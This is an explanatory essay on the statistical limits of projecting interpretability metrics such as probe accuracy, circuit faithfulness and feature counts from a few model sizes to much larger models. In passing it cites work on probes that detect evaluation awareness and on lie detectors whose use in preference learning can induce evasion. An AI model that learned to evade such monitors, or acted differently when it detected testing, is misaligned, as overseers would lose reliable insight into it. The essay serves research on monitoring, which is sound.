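# Extrapolating interpretability metrics from a handful of model sizes: the statistical limits

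## What is projected, from which models, and by what argument

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next piece of text. Engineers choose how to train the model, but nobody writes the computation it learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

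Finding out whether it does requires measurements from models of different sizes. Researchers score how readable the internals are in a few models, fit a trend to the scores, and extend it to models ten or a hundred times larger, which they often cannot inspect or afford to run. This extrapolation depends on assumptions beyond the measurements themselves.

### The metrics

An interpretability metric is a number for how well people can read or explain some part of a model's internals. Three are common.

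To measure probe accuracy, researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, on a model's activations (the intermediate numbers that a layer computes for a given text). Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers, which take a reading without changing the model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to separate true statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" from copies with the Marine Corps swapped in. They score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC. On the largest model they tested, the error was 0.056, so the probe put a random true statement and a random false one in the right order about 94% of the time.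 A good score means that the layer contains the information, but as Sawant and Krejčí point out, it does not explain how the model uses it.

A circuit is a small part of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out a given task. Circuit faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour on the task that the circuit reproduces when researchers switch off or replace the rest of the model. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". If the full model favours "Sally" as the next word by 4.0 points over the runner-up, and the circuit alone favours it by 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 90%.

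Researchers count features because neurons rarely match concepts one to one. Networks represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons (superposition), so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a few entries in a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry, or feature, stands for one concept. The feature count is the number of distinct features this method attributes to the model. If the dictionary has 65,536 entries and 5,536 never activate on the test text, the count is 60,000.

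### The models

Model size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets; "7B" stands for seven billion of them. Sizes differ by such large factors that researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten (an order of magnitude, or decade) takes up the same distance. A model family is a group of models of several sizes that one developer releases together under one name. Families are the usual raw material for a size trend, and most of them are short. These are the five that Wu and Wei probed:

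| Family and developer | Sizes probed | Range | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 7 | 0.5B to 72B | 144 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 4 | 0.8B to 9B | 11 |
| Gemma-4 (Google) | 4 | about 2B to 31B | about 15 |
| Ministral-3 (Mistral) | 3 | 3B to 14B | 4.7 |
| OLMo-3 (Allen Institute for AI) | 2 | 7B and 32B | 4.6 |

The largest models in use are far outside these ranges. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) is the first open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total but uses only about 104 billion parameters at a time, according to a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The two figures differ by a factor of 27, and placing the model on a size axis requires choosing one. Closed models are harder to place because their developers seldom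 publish even the number of parameters.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) estimated how far the models that interpretability researchers study lag in size behind openly released language models. They started from the 411 works in the bibliography of a 2024 survey of interpretability. They dropped surveys, papers without model experiments, papers that used only closed or custom models, and anything from before 2019, which left 184 papers. For each paper they recorded the largest model studied. The median released model was 2.7 times the size of the median studied one in 2019–2020 and 10.3 times the size in 2024.

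They also looked at ability, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Of the surveyed papers since February 2023, 60.6% worked on models that score below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. The papers come from one survey's bibliography, which is not a random sample of the field, and the figures describe 2024. They counted only the largest model from each paper, so the typical experiment may have used a smaller one.

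*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a later count covering all of science, linked 1,629 foundation models (large pretrained models that other people adapt) to 522,248 papers citing them. In 2015 the mean model that scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the mean model that developers built. By 2024 the mean model built was 6.9 times larger than the mean model adopted. The 6.9 compares means and includes image models, so it does not replace the 10.3 for interpretability, but the direction is the same. The lag is extreme in interpretability research on how models handle syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of that research, attributes 30% of all results to Google's 2018 BERT alone and 58% to BERT and its variants. The larger of the two original BERT models has about 340 million parameters.

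The reasons for using small models are practical. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) used the largest model from each family's latest release that would run on one A100, the biggest GPU the researchers had, which limited them to 27B parameters. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, used a 2B model because experiments on it run fast and because other people had already built SAEs and circuit-tracing tools for it. Each new tool for a small model makes that model more attractive to the next team.

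### A projection from three sizes

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to detect wrong answers. The network takes the activations of one middle layer while a language model processes a question, and outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly. To see how model size matters, the paper tests this detector on Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, using WebQuestions (about 6,000 open-ended questions about named things) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects).

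AUROC stayed level on WebQuestions and rose on MMLU-Pro. AURAC, which summarises how accurate the remaining answers are as the detector discards more of those it rates lowest, rose on both. On MMLU-Pro, the 32B model's AURAC was 12.7 points higher than the 7B model's. From this the team concludes, "we expect our method to be even more effective on frontier models", meaning models with hundreds of billions of parameters. In the discussion section they call this a conjecture and suggest that larger models may do more computation that never reaches the output text, which would leave more for a detector to find in the middle layers.

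The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the trend is thin. AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranks right answers above wrong ones, improved on only one of two sets of questions. AURAC mixes the detector's skill with the language model's own. A detector that ranked answers at random would get an AURAC equal to the model's accuracy, so the score rises when a larger model answers more questions correctly, even if the detector is no better. The projection also covers a wider range than the data. The three measured sizes span a factor of 4.6, while a model with 300 billion parameters is 9.4 times the size of the largest one measured.

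Other papers use the same reasoning. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internals to choose new vocabulary entries for languages whose words would otherwise be split into many fragments. The savings grew with size across four Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 9B, except at 4B. The researchers suggest that larger models benefit more from methods of this kind, and they suspect that the 4B model was an exception because of its tendency to produce "thinking" text. They may be right about the 4B model, but it is one of only four data points, and they explained it after seeing that it missed the trend.

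### The argument in five premises

Neither paper sets out its reasoning step by step. In the simplest version, with N for the number of parameters and y for the metric (or its logarithm), a researcher fits a line to the measured models,

y = a + b · log N,

and reads off y at the N of a much larger model. The truth probe of Wu and Wei makes a good numerical case. They fitted the probe error E of the seven Qwen2.5 models with a power law, E = A · N^(-α), which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With N in billions, they got A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so every tenfold increase in size multiplies the error by 10^(-0.22), or about 0.60. At 72B the fitted error is 0.059, close to the measured 0.056. Extend the line to a model with 720 billion parameters and it gives 0.035.

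For 0.035 to be a sound prediction, five things have to be true.

1. **There are enough points, precise enough, to fix a trend.** A line has two constants, so the three sizes in *DRIFT* leave a single spare point to show how far the measurements scatter. A standard formula turns that scatter into a range for the prediction.
2. **The metric measures the same thing at every size.** AURAC is a doubtful case, because it moves with the language model's accuracy as well as with the quality of the detector.
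3. **The models lie on one curve.** All three models in *DRIFT* are Qwen2.5 models, but the frontier models in its conclusion come from other families, which may follow other lines.
4. **The models differ only in size.** They seldom do. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six models and finds that the design of the attention mechanism, the component that moves information between words, predicted the shape of a circuit better than the parameter count did.
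5. **The curve keeps its shape beyond the data.** *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, is candid on this point: its experiments at 2–3B and 7–9B do not tell whether much larger systems behave in the same way.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows: the larger model will score about what the line gives at its size.

More measurements of the same kind would strengthen only the first premise. Measuring each of the seven Qwen2.5 models a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of the Qwen2.5 line, but it wouldn't show whether another developer's model lies on it. The only direct test of the fifth premise is to measure a larger model, and anyone who can do that has less need of the projection.

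### Why people want projections, and the best case for them

Safety teams use probes to monitor deployed models in real time because probes add almost no compute. But every new model needs a new probe, and Wu and Wei point out that a team doesn't know how well the best one will work, or how many labels it needs, until it has collected labels and compared many probe designs. A forecast from smaller models would let the team plan before the new model exists. Outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of closed frontier models, so a trend from small open models may be the only quantitative evidence they can offer about them. Projections also bear on where research effort should go. If circuit faithfulness fell steadily with model size, years of careful work on 2B models would be less valuable than it seems.

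The best reason to think such forecasts can work comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is roughly the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and computation, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the estimate of the best balance between parameters and data in 2022. Wu and Wei report that both groups checked their fits on larger, held-out models. Developers now use such laws to choose a model's size and the amount of data before they pay for training.

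The method still works on unusual designs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes small training runs across three orders of magnitude of computation, some of them on models built so that people can understand their representations. The paper fits curves to these runs and extrapolates to Steerling, an 8B model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (word fragments). It predicts Steerling's loss to within 0.11 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms). It also extrapolates interpretability metrics, but the result it reports for them is much looser, that the fits keep Steerling's metrics within their natural ranges.

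Success in extrapolating loss might carry over to interpretability because probes read representations built during pretraining, and a model that predicts text better probably represents the relevant facts more cleanly. Wu and Wei treat probe error as the counterpart of test loss. Their seven Qwen2.5 points fall close to a straight line, and forecasts for the next larger model in a family were mostly close. These results are some evidence for the analogy, at least for probes.

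Loss has advantages that most interpretability metrics lack, however. Researchers compute it the same way at every size, on the same held-out text. They train the whole series of models themselves with one recipe, so they control what changes between runs, and they can add small models, which take little compute, whenever the fit looks uncertain. Eventually someone trains the larger model, and the prediction can be checked against its measured loss. Interpretability researchers mostly work with whatever models developers have released. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that available models reflect particular research and commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. For researchers who want more control, it recommends two open projects, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose largest models have 12 billion and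 32 billion parameters.

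## How wide a projection from four to eight sizes must be

The first premise is that the measured sizes are enough to determine a trend. Wu and Wei probed five families, the major open ones that still include dense base models at several sizes. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, and a base model has had pretraining but no later training as an assistant. Only three of the five families have four or more sizes, so a trend within one family can be fitted to about four to eight points at best. Regression theory can be used to check whether that is enough.

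### Fitting the line

This worked example uses six scores from *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026), which measure how well a probe separates test prompts from prompts typical of real use in Qwen2.5 models. In the table, x is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size in billions of parameters, so an increase of 1 in x is a tenfold increase in size.

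| Size | x | AUROC | Fitted line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −0.301 | 0.711 | 0.752 | −0.041 |
| 1.5B | 0.176 | 0.791 | 0.748 | +0.043 |
| 3B | 0.477 | 0.792 | 0.746 | +0.046 |
| 7B | 0.845 | 0.690 | 0.743 | −0.053 |
| 14B | 1.146 | 0.754 | 0.741 | +0.013 |
| 32B | 1.505 | 0.730 | 0.738 | −0.008 |

The average of the x values, x̄, is 0.641, which corresponds to a 4.4B model. The average score, ȳ, is 0.745. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses. It needs two sums over the six models:

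Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)² = 2.174

Sxy = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = −0.0167

Sxx measures how widely the sizes spread along the axis. Sxy is positive when larger models tend to score higher and negative when they tend to score lower. The slope is the ratio of the two, b = Sxy / Sxx = −0.0077, so AUROC falls by about 0.008 for every tenfold increase in size. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, which gives

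ŷ = 0.745 − 0.0077 · (x − 0.641).

A model with one trillion parameters sits at x₀ = 3, where the line reads 0.727.

The misses in the last column show how far the models scatter around the line. Their typical size is

s = √(Σ miss² / (n − 2)) = √(0.00868 / 4) = 0.0466,

where n is the number of sizes. The division is by n − 2 because any two points lie exactly on some line, however noisy they are, and only the points beyond two carry information about scatter. Statisticians call the number left over the degrees of freedom. Six sizes leave four, four sizes leave two, and three sizes leave one.

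### From the line to an interval

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a new measurement with a stated probability, usually 95%. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a regression course, gives the formula for a straight line:

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

The formula follows from writing the prediction as ŷ = ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄) and identifying its sources of error. Let σ be the true standard deviation of model scores around the true line, so a single score has variance σ².

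Even if the fitted line were exactly right, the new model's score would differ from it by an error with variance σ², which gives the 1 under the root. The height of the line may also be off, because it depends on ȳ, the average of n scores. If the scores are independent, ȳ has variance σ²/n, which gives the 1/n.

The remaining term comes from the slope. Since b = Σ(x − x̄)y / Sxx, the slope is a weighted sum of the scores, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which equals σ²/Sxx. An error in the slope doesn't affect the prediction at the centre of the data, where x₀ = x̄. Away from the centre, it shifts the prediction by the slope's error multiplied by the distance, as LibreTexts' *Confidence interval for the mean and prediction intervals for a new observation* explains, so the variance from the slope grows with the square of the distance. A wide spread of sizes makes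 Sxx large, which reduces this term. The errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the square root of the total is in the units of the score.

Because σ is unknown, the formula uses the estimate s, with the multiplier t to account for the uncertainty in s. If σ were known, the multiplier for a 95% interval would be 1.96. With few degrees of freedom, s can easily be too small by chance, so t is larger. With four degrees of freedom, t is 2.776.

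For Qwen2.5 at one trillion parameters, the three terms under the root are 1, 0.167 and 2.559, which sum to 3.726. The square root is 1.930, so the half-width is 2.776 × 0.0466 × 1.930 = 0.250, and the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.98.

The projection interval from six measurements on models up to 32B runs from chance to almost perfect probe performance. It is nearly five times as wide as the gap between the best and worst measured scores.

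Distance from the middle of the data accounts for over two thirds of the total under the square root. The half-width is 0.14 at 4.4B, in the middle of the data, and 0.16 at 32B, the largest model measured. It grows to 0.25 at one trillion and 0.29 at 3.2 trillion, a hundred times the largest model. At 3.2 trillion, the upper end of the interval is 1.01, above the maximum possible AUROC of 1, because a straight-line fit has no upper limit.

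The shaded band around some published trend lines is a confidence interval, which is narrower than the prediction interval because it covers only the position of the line and leaves out the 1 under the root. For Qwen2.5 at one trillion parameters, it runs from 0.51 to 0.94. With more models, the confidence interval at the centre of the data would shrink towards zero width, but the prediction interval would stay at about two σ on either side because a new model would still deviate from the line. Forecasting the score of one particular larger model therefore requires the prediction interval.

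The nearly flat slope is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Its standard error is s/√Sxx = 0.032, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.095 to +0.080 per tenfold increase. Increasing size could make the probe substantially better or much worse. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) is careful about small samples. Its regressions have three constants, one more than a line, and the team excludes any with fewer than five complete rows of data. When nine rows don't show a difference between two effects, the team attributes this to too little data rather than concluding that the effects are equal.

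A seventh model would narrow the projection most if it were at the large end of the size range. If the scatter stayed at 0.0466, adding the 72B member of the family would cut the half-width at one trillion parameters from 0.25 to 0.19. Adding a model near 4.4B instead would cut it only to 0.23, because a model in the middle of the range adds almost no information about the slope.

### What each extra size buys

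The multiplier t falls quickly at first, then slowly, as sizes are added. The t values below are from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*. The last two columns give the half-width of a 95% prediction interval as a multiple of s, for sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis over a hundredfold range, such as 0.5B to 50B.

| Sizes | Degrees of freedom | t | Half-width at 10× the largest | Half-width at 100× the largest |
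|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 23.2 s | 30.7 s |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 7.5 s | 9.9 s |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 5.3 s | 7.0 s |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.5 s | 5.8 s |
| 7 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.0 s | 5.2 s |
| 8 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.7 s | 4.7 s |

If a metric typically deviates from its fitted line by 0.02, a projection to ten times the largest model has an interval of ±0.15 with four sizes and ±0.07 with eight. Most of the narrowing comes from the first few added sizes: going from three to four cuts the interval by two thirds, while going from seven to eight cuts it by less than a tenth.

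These figures are too optimistic for most families, because a hundredfold range of sizes is unusual. The half-width depends on the projected distance relative to the measured range. Projecting a factor of 10 beyond four sizes that span a factor of 10 gives a half-width of 9.9 s, the same as projecting a factor of 100 beyond four sizes that span a factor of 100. Qwen3.5, with sizes from 0.8B to 9B, is close to the first case.

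The three-size projection in *DRIFT* is much wider, with a half-width of 39 s at 300B. For the projection to be accurate to ±0.05 there, the three measured scores would have to lie only about 0.001 from their fitted line.

A handful of sizes can support a useful forecast when the models follow a line closely. For example, Wu and Wei's power law for a truth probe predicts an error (1 − AUROC) of 0.035 at 720B. On logarithmic axes, the line accounts for 94% of the variation among their seven Qwen2.5 models, which implies that its fitted errors are typically off by about 11%. The same formula then gives a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.054 for the error, or 0.946 to 0.977 for AUROC. A safety team could plan with that interval if the power law holds up to 720B.

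Wu and Wei also have some direct evidence that extra sizes help. They fitted their law to the smallest Qwen2.5 models and forecast the next one up, counting a forecast as good if it came within 0.02 of the measured error. The number of good forecasts rose from 7 of 12 with three sizes in the fit to 10 of 12 with six. An improvement is expected from the table, but a difference of three forecasts in twelve could easily be luck.

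### Tests that use only the order

A permutation test can check whether scores rise with model size at all. It requires very few assumptions and does not assume that the relationship is a straight line. If size had no effect, every ordering of the scores by size would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of orderings with an upward trend at least as strong as the observed one, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

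Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, compares fuel economy with weight for five cars. Heavier cars tended to get fewer miles per gallon, with a correlation of −0.64. Five values have 120 possible orderings, and 14 of them give a correlation at least that low. Doubling that share to allow for patterns in either direction gives p = 28/120, or 0.23. The standard t-test, which assumes normally distributed data, gives 0.24. A correlation of −0.64 over five points could therefore easily arise by chance.

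The number of orderings also limits how small p can get. Four sizes have 24 orderings, of which one rises perfectly and one falls perfectly, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. No trend over four sizes can therefore pass the 0.05 threshold on order alone. The minimum is 2/6 with three sizes, 2/120 (0.017) with five, and 2/720 (0.003) with six. Hemerik mentions another valid definition of the two-sided p-value, based on the absolute value of the correlation, whose minimum at five points is 1/120. That minimum applies to raw values, where reversing the order rarely gives a correlation of exactly the same size and opposite sign. With ranks it always does, so the minimum is still 2/120. A researcher who predicted a rise before seeing any data may use a one-sided test, which halves the minimum to 0.042 at four sizes, just under the threshold.

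*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports lie detector scores of 0.981, 0.989, 0.993 and 0.995 at 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. The score rises with each increase in size, which the researchers connect with their intuition that larger models represent deception more clearly. They may well be right, but with only four sizes, p is 0.083.

The four AUROCs fall short of a perfect score by 0.019, 0.011, 0.007 and 0.005. A power law fitted to these gaps predicts a gap of 0.002 at one trillion parameters, with a 95% interval from 0.0003 to 0.011, a 32-fold range. Although this interval spans only 0.989 to 0.9997 in AUROC, the trillion-parameter detector could make more errors than the 8B one or a twentieth as many.

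### A correlation across models

Some trend claims rest on a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Even when the correlation is high, such as 0.81, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of models measured.

*TORA* (2026), a paper on assembling 3D shapes from parts, is unusual in reporting intervals for correlations over so few models. The team scored six pretrained 3D encoders with several probes and correlated the scores with the accuracy of the assembly system that each encoder helped to train. The probe for surfaces where parts touch had r = 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.99. A measure of how well the encoder separated an object's parts had r = 0.81, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.98. A third probe had r = 0.51, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.93, and the team softened their wording about it.

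They used a method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. A correlation can't exceed 1, so its errors are lopsided, and Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to even them out:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the Fisher z scale, the standard error is close to 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. The 95% interval is z plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with each end converted back into a correlation.

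For r = 0.81, z is 1.127. With six models the standard error is 0.58, so the interval reaches down to about zero. If the same r came from twelve models, the standard error would fall to 1/√9 = 0.33, and the interval for z would run from 0.474 to 1.780, which corresponds to correlations from 0.44 to 0.94. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, so size could explain from a fifth to nine tenths of the differences among the models.

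Raising the lower end of the interval from 0.44 to 0.7 would take about sixty models. The true interval is also wider than 0.44 to 0.94, because the calculation treats the models as independent draws. Models from one family share training data and design, so twelve models from three or four families provide less information than twelve unrelated ones.

### A nearly perfect line through three points

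Manek also probed three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's earlier family. The scores were 0.756 at 2B, 0.660 at 9B and 0.586 at 27B. The fitted line falls by 0.150 for every tenfold increase in size and accounts for nearly all the variation in the scores (R² = 0.9998), whereas the line for the six Qwen2.5 models accounts for almost none (R² = 0.015).

Extending the Gemma line gives an AUROC of 0.5, the score for random guessing, at about 100B and 0.351 at one trillion. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the two kinds of prompt in the wrong order more often than not. Manek reports the best score over all layers of a model, so for that score to be 0.351, the probe would have to rank prompts backwards at every layer, and do so more reliably as models grew. Nothing in the three measurements suggests that, so the line must stop fitting the models somewhere between 27B and one trillion.

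The high R² does not reveal this because it depends on a single coincidence. A line drawn through the 2B and 27B scores passes through 0.658 at 9B, where the measured score is 0.660. That difference of 0.002 is the only evidence of scatter in the data. Three points also often fall close to a line by chance. If size had no effect and the scores were drawn at random from one normal distribution, half of all such triples would have an R² above 0.5, one in five above 0.9, and about one in sixteen above 0.99.

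For Gemma 2's three scores, the ordinary t-test gives p = 0.01 for the slope, because an R² as high as 0.9998 would occur only about once in a hundred triples if there were no trend. The permutation test, which uses only the order of the scores, gives p = 2/6, or about 0.33. The t-test's p-value is lower because it assumes a straight line with normally distributed scatter, and three points are too few to check either assumption.

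The prediction interval has the same problem. The typical miss s is 0.0018, the multiplier t is 12.7, and the square root is 2.87, so the 95% interval at one trillion runs from 0.28 to 0.42, a fairly narrow range around an implausible value. Even with a multiplier of 12.7, the interval is too narrow if s is far too small. With one degree of freedom, s comes out at less than a tenth of the true scatter about 8% of the time. That may well have happened here, because Manek's test set has only 400 prompts, and sampling alone gives each score an error of roughly 0.027, fifteen times as large as s. Using 0.027 in place of s, with the smaller multiplier of 1.96, widens the interval to between 0.20 and 0.50.

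Noise in the scores is only part of the problem, because the interval also assumes that the fitted line has the right shape. Suppose instead that the probe's advantage over guessing, the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5, shrinks with size as a power law. The three advantages are 0.256, 0.160 and 0.086, and a power law fitted to them passes within 0.016 of every measured score, well within the sampling error. At one trillion parameters, it predicts an AUROC of 0.52. Applying the prediction-interval formula to this curve on logarithmic axes gives a range that starts just above 0.50 and extends past the maximum of 1.

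The same three scores therefore give two 95% intervals that do not overlap, 0.28 to 0.42 and 0.50 upwards. Each interval is correct if the curve used to calculate it is correct. Neither accounts for the chance that the researcher chose the wrong curve, and no term in the formula could, because s depends only on the curve's errors at the measured sizes.

For this reason, Penn State approves the formula only for values of x within the scope of the data, and *Prediction and Robustness*, a set of statistics course notes, warns that there is no evidence that a linear relationship continues outside the observed range. A projection to a model thirty times larger than any measured breaks that condition. The Qwen2.5 interval of 0.48 to 0.98 assumes that the straight line holds all the way from 32B to one trillion parameters, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the line holds.

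## Whether a metric measures the same thing at every size

The regression formulas treat every score as a measurement of the same quantity. If the way researchers measure it changes with model size, the effect of that change will look like a difference between the models. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is identical in every model, but the procedure for picking a layer inflates the score by 0.01 more with each tenfold increase in size. The fitted line will rise at the same rate, and measuring more models will only make the false slope look more certain.

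Circuit faithfulness, feature counts and probe scores depend on settings the researcher chooses, and several of those settings affect the results differently in small and large models.

### How researchers score a circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is one that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. It handles sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a bag to someone, where the natural next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it, meaning that they replaced those activations with values that carry no information about the answer. They then compared the raw scores (logits) for the two names. With M for the full model and F for the ablated one,

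faithfulness = 100 × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong).

At 100%, the circuit separates the names by as much as the full model does. A score above 100% means it separates them by more, and a negative score means it ranks the wrong name higher. Wang and colleagues got 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with seemingly minor changes. Cutting individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. The score fell when they replaced the removed activations with those from one other prompt instead of an average over many, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only the positions the circuit does not specify. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, while others gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues also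 compared the methods of seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two were the same.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the full model separates the names by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit separates them by 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the differences first shows the circuit recovering 2.0 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score on their circuit too.

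The per-prompt version is especially risky in a study of model size because it divides by the full model's margin, which is close to zero in a small model that can barely do the task. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, even in a model that does the task well. The smallest models are also at one end of the size range, where an error changes the fitted slope most.

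The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because the model was compiled from a short program instead of trained. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros removes the positions and breaks the program, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection is left out. Each result is correct for the ablation used. A faithfulness trend is therefore specific to one ablation method, and results from teams that use different methods cannot be combined into a single trend.

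### Circuits across the Pythia family

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made the best-known case that circuits carry over between model sizes. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and have 154 saved checkpoints each. They tested behaviour in models from 70M to 12B parameters and searched for circuits in models up to 2.8B. The four tasks were indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a year so that it falls after a given one, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each model, task and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

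The results were broadly similar across model sizes. The attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every size. For name identification, the share of performance that ran through each step of the algorithm was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that do the final step, in every model from 160M to 2.8B parameters.

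The individual components were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one attention head began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while other heads continued to perform the task. The larger models also use one type of head that Pythia-160M does not. Tigges and colleagues concluded that work on small models can sometimes inform work on larger ones, but warned that the results might differ for harder tasks, which allow more than one solution.

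Larger models also had circuits with more components. The reported correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for two of the tasks, 0.9 for the year task and 0.6 for pronouns. With Pythia's six sizes from 70M to 2.8B, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of about −0.22 to 0.97 for the 0.72, −0.41 to 0.95 for the 0.6, and 0.33 to 0.99 for the 0.9. Only the interval for the year task excludes zero.

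In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues studied the family again, using five sizes from 70M to 1.4B parameters, a 20-fold range. Their main task was copying, in which the model should produce D after seeing a sequence such as A B C D, some filler words, and A B C again. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a control set that mixed the bands. They ran the search three times for each of these five conditions at each size, which produced 75 circuits.

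The search method, ACDC, starts from the whole model and removes each connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. For comparison, the team used EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients and keeps the most important ones. In the table, accuracy is the share of test sequences on which the circuit alone gives the right word, and overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

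| Pythia size | Connections in the full model | Share ACDC keeps | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG at the same circuit size | Overlap between repeated ACDC runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

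The share of connections in the circuit falls from 31% to 3%, but most of this apparent trend toward sparser circuits comes from the increase in the total number of connections. The 1B model has 16 layers of 8 heads and the 410M model has 24 layers of 16, so the 1B model has an eighth as many connections and a higher share of them in its circuit. On logarithmic axes, the number of connections accounts for 95% of the variation in the share, and the number of parameters for 71%. Some of that difference is automatic, because the share is calculated by dividing by the number of connections, but a projection still needs the larger model's architecture as well as its size.

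Counting connections instead of taking their share gives a different result. The circuits have roughly 410, 1,410, 3,550, 910 and 2,260 connections, with no steady trend above 160M. Tigges and colleagues counted components at a fixed level of performance and found that the number grew with model size. Within a single family, circuit size can therefore grow, shrink or vary without a steady trend, depending on how the researcher normalises it.

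Circuit size also depends on the threshold, which Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model to balance a small circuit against a close match to the full model. They accepted a looser match at larger sizes. On the control set, the KL divergence between the circuit's word probabilities and the full model's, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.24 at 70M and 0.50 at 1.4B. Moving to the next threshold on their grid changed circuit size by a factor of two or three. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of connections, and their circuits differ in size by a factor of 1.6, which is less than the change from one step on the grid.

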